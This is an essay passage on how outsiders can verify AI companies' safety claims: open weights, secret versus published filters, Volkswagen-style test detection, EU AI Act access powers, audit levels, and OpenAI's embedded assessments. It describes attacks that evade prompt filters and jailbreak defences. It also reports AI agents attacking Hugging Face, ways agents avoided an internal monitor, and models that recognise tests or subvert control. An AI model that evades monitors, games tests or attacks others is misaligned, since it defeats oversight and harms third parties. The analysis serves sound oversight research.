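Publishing weights is also permanent. When OpenAI released its open-weight models, it acknowledged that attackers could retrain them to remove the refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or withdraw access. Nobel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J.

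Whether publication suits claim B therefore depends on whether the model could be of real help with a biological weapon. If it couldn't, losing the refusals hardly matters. Otherwise, publishing the model to prove that it refuses would defeat the purpose of the refusals, and confidential testing is the better choice.

### Does publishing a filter weaken it?

Security engineers are usually suspicious of anyone who says that a protection works only while it is secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, so that only the key has to stay secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a cipher that thousands of soldiers have learned takes far longer.

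Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Anyone can read how the standard cipher AES works, but an attacker without a 128-bit key still has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) keys to try. Publication has made AES more trustworthy, because cryptographers have attacked it for more than 25 years without finding a practical way to break it.

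An approval check fits the principle well because it doesn't depend on secrecy, but a learned filter fits badly because it has no key. Anyone who has the filter's weights can search for dangerous requests that it misses. The company can retrain the filter, but the new version will miss other requests, and some of the old attacks may still work.

Suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets a dangerous request past the filter. An attacker who has the filter's weights and can test 1,000 rewordings a second will find one in about ten seconds on average, and nobody will notice. An attacker who can only use the company's service, which closes an account after 20 blocked requests, will need about 500 accounts.

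In 2025 Hackett and colleagues attacked six systems that detect malicious prompts, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. They used models they could inspect to work out which words mattered most, and this improved their attacks on systems they could not inspect. One company's published filter can therefore help attackers evade another company's secret one. But secrecy alone gave poor protection, because some of the attacks only altered characters in the text, which requires no access to the weights. In some cases the researchers evaded detection every time.

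Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Neither team measured how much longer the same filter would have lasted if kept secret, so the size of secrecy's effect is unknown.

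The objection to publication is therefore sound for a filter's weights and exact threshold, but unconvincing for the code that calls the filter or the list of what it is meant to block. The company could publish the code, the list and a hash of the weights, and let inspectors test the filter in confidence. Users would then have to trust the inspectors' account of how much it catches.

### Would source access have exposed Volkswagen?

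In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The cars controlled their emissions fully during a test, but on the road they gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

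The first strong evidence of Volkswagen's emissions cheating came from road tests that did not require access to any code. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in two Volkswagens, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that one exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times.

Whether the source code would have exposed the fraud depends on whether reviewers also had the calibration data, a large set of numbers that adapts the engine controller to each model of car. Contag and colleagues analysed the software in 2017 and found that it compared the distance a car had travelled with stored curves that matched the official test cycles. Those curves were in the calibration data. The test detection itself was in the code that Bosch supplied with the controller, where it passed as a function related to engine noise. With only the source, a reviewer could have seen an unremarkable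 function that read some numbers from elsewhere. To prove the fraud, the reviewer would also have needed those numbers and the idea of plotting them against the official tests.

The source alone would probably not have been enough in 2015, because a person would have had to find that function among thousands. An AI reviewer told to look for anything that behaves differently under test conditions would have a much better chance of finding it. Once Contag and colleagues knew the pattern, their software searched about 900 versions of the compiled program and found a possible cheating function in more than 400.

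In July 2015, two months before it accused Volkswagen of cheating, the EPA opposed a copyright exemption that would have made it easier to study car software. It feared that owners would alter their engines and pollute more. The worry about filters is much the same, and in this case restricting access also helped hide Volkswagen's cheating.

An AI company could cheat in the same way with a few lines of code that recognise a tester's account and send its requests to a safer model. Reading the server's code and settings could expose this. If the model itself has learned to recognise tests, the code contains no such lines. The nearest equivalent to a road test is then to send ordinary-looking requests to the live service.

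### When authorities can demand source code

The EU's AI Act lets authorities see source code but makes it a last resort for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 74*, on the European Commission's website, gives the text as of 27 July 2026. National authorities can get full access to documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they give reasons and meet both of these conditions:

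- they need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- they have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the company's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

This order makes sense for learned behaviour, because reading the code reveals little about it. It is less suitable for something like claim A, where reading a few hundred lines of code may settle what months of testing can't. It would also be awkward in a case like Volkswagen's, because the cars passed their tests and an authority would have had to suspect the tests before it could ask for the code.

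The European Commission has wider powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under *Article 92* of the Act, its AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act if the information already gathered is not enough. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, but must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

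Detailed rules followed in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, which should make it harder to treat the examiners differently. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential.

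These provisions give access to officials and their experts, not to the public. The Act encourages publication by relaxing some obligations for models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Nobel and colleagues criticise it for not demanding more openness about training data in return.

Trade agreements can limit when a government may demand source code from foreign companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in July 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from the others. Regulators and courts may still require a company to provide the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against leaks.

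Other agreements have similar bans with different limits. The ban in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mainly Pacific countries, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the EU and the UK makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect users' safety online.

A regulator who investigates one company's agent after an accident is therefore unlikely to break these agreements. A law that required every foreign company to disclose its code before selling an agent could break some of them. It isn't clear how the clauses apply to weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

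### Levels of outside access

Most outside inspection of AI companies is still voluntary, and reports often leave readers unsure how much the inspectors could see. In a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a little internal information | Possible already |
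| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the models' internals, records of computing use, safety documents and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough about systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

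Audits at the two lower levels can catch a careless company's mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical fingerprints to check that the model they examined is the one users get.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A company may protect its best-known model well while running a riskier one internally or offering it to one customer with weaker limits. An audit of the public service would not cover either use.

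They also recommend having auditors disclose their financial ties and finding ways to pay them that don't depend on the companies they audit. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* comments that the proposal still doesn't settle who will do the audits or who will pay for them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

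OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the programme on 16 November, with four organisations. According to the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors may receive source code, training data, copies of models from different stages of training, and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

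- Apollo Research is to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, with a team of six.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is to study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

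Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will also publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

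Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may reveal that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what was left out.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessments were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who can point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

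By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and was disappointed that Apollo had spoken out while talks continued. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

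Even limited access can be useful. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they started testing. Nobody could have discovered this from a public repository. But when the company decides what its assessors may examine, a report that finds no problems is weak evidence about whatever they did not examine. The Commission can back requests for the same kinds of access with the threat of a fine.

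OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessors. These principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because a report on an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could postpone an embarrassing finding indefinitely.

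### Are there claims worth verifying?

Cotra believes it is premature to discuss verifying and auditing companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on those tests. Companies' claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

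Cotra therefore wants outsiders to work more like scientists than auditors. They would propose hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence inside companies and publish as much of it as they can, so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators. Cotra admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack fell short of this because it left out the prompts and code METR used.

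The best reply is that preparing to check a claim often makes it precise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, proposes organising assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then lists four claims a developer should be able to make: training did not reward subversion, strong tests did not find a tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it.

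One documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about detection is still vague, but a tester can make it more precise by planting examples. If a monitor catches all 100 cases in a random sample of planted ones, the tester can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of cases of that kind, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This makes the claim checkable partly by narrowing it to the kinds of cases planted, and Cotra could fairly answer that a model's real attempts may look nothing like them.

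A company that discloses evidence also has to provide some way to verify it. If it publishes 10,000 test transcripts, scientists can learn little unless they know which model produced the transcripts and whether the company left out the worst ones. Hashes, attested test records and inspectors with access to the original logs can help establish both.

Cotra's objection is also weak against narrower claims. A company can already state precisely that its system asks before deleting a file, or sends every request through a filter, and outsiders can check such claims without a mature science of AI risk.
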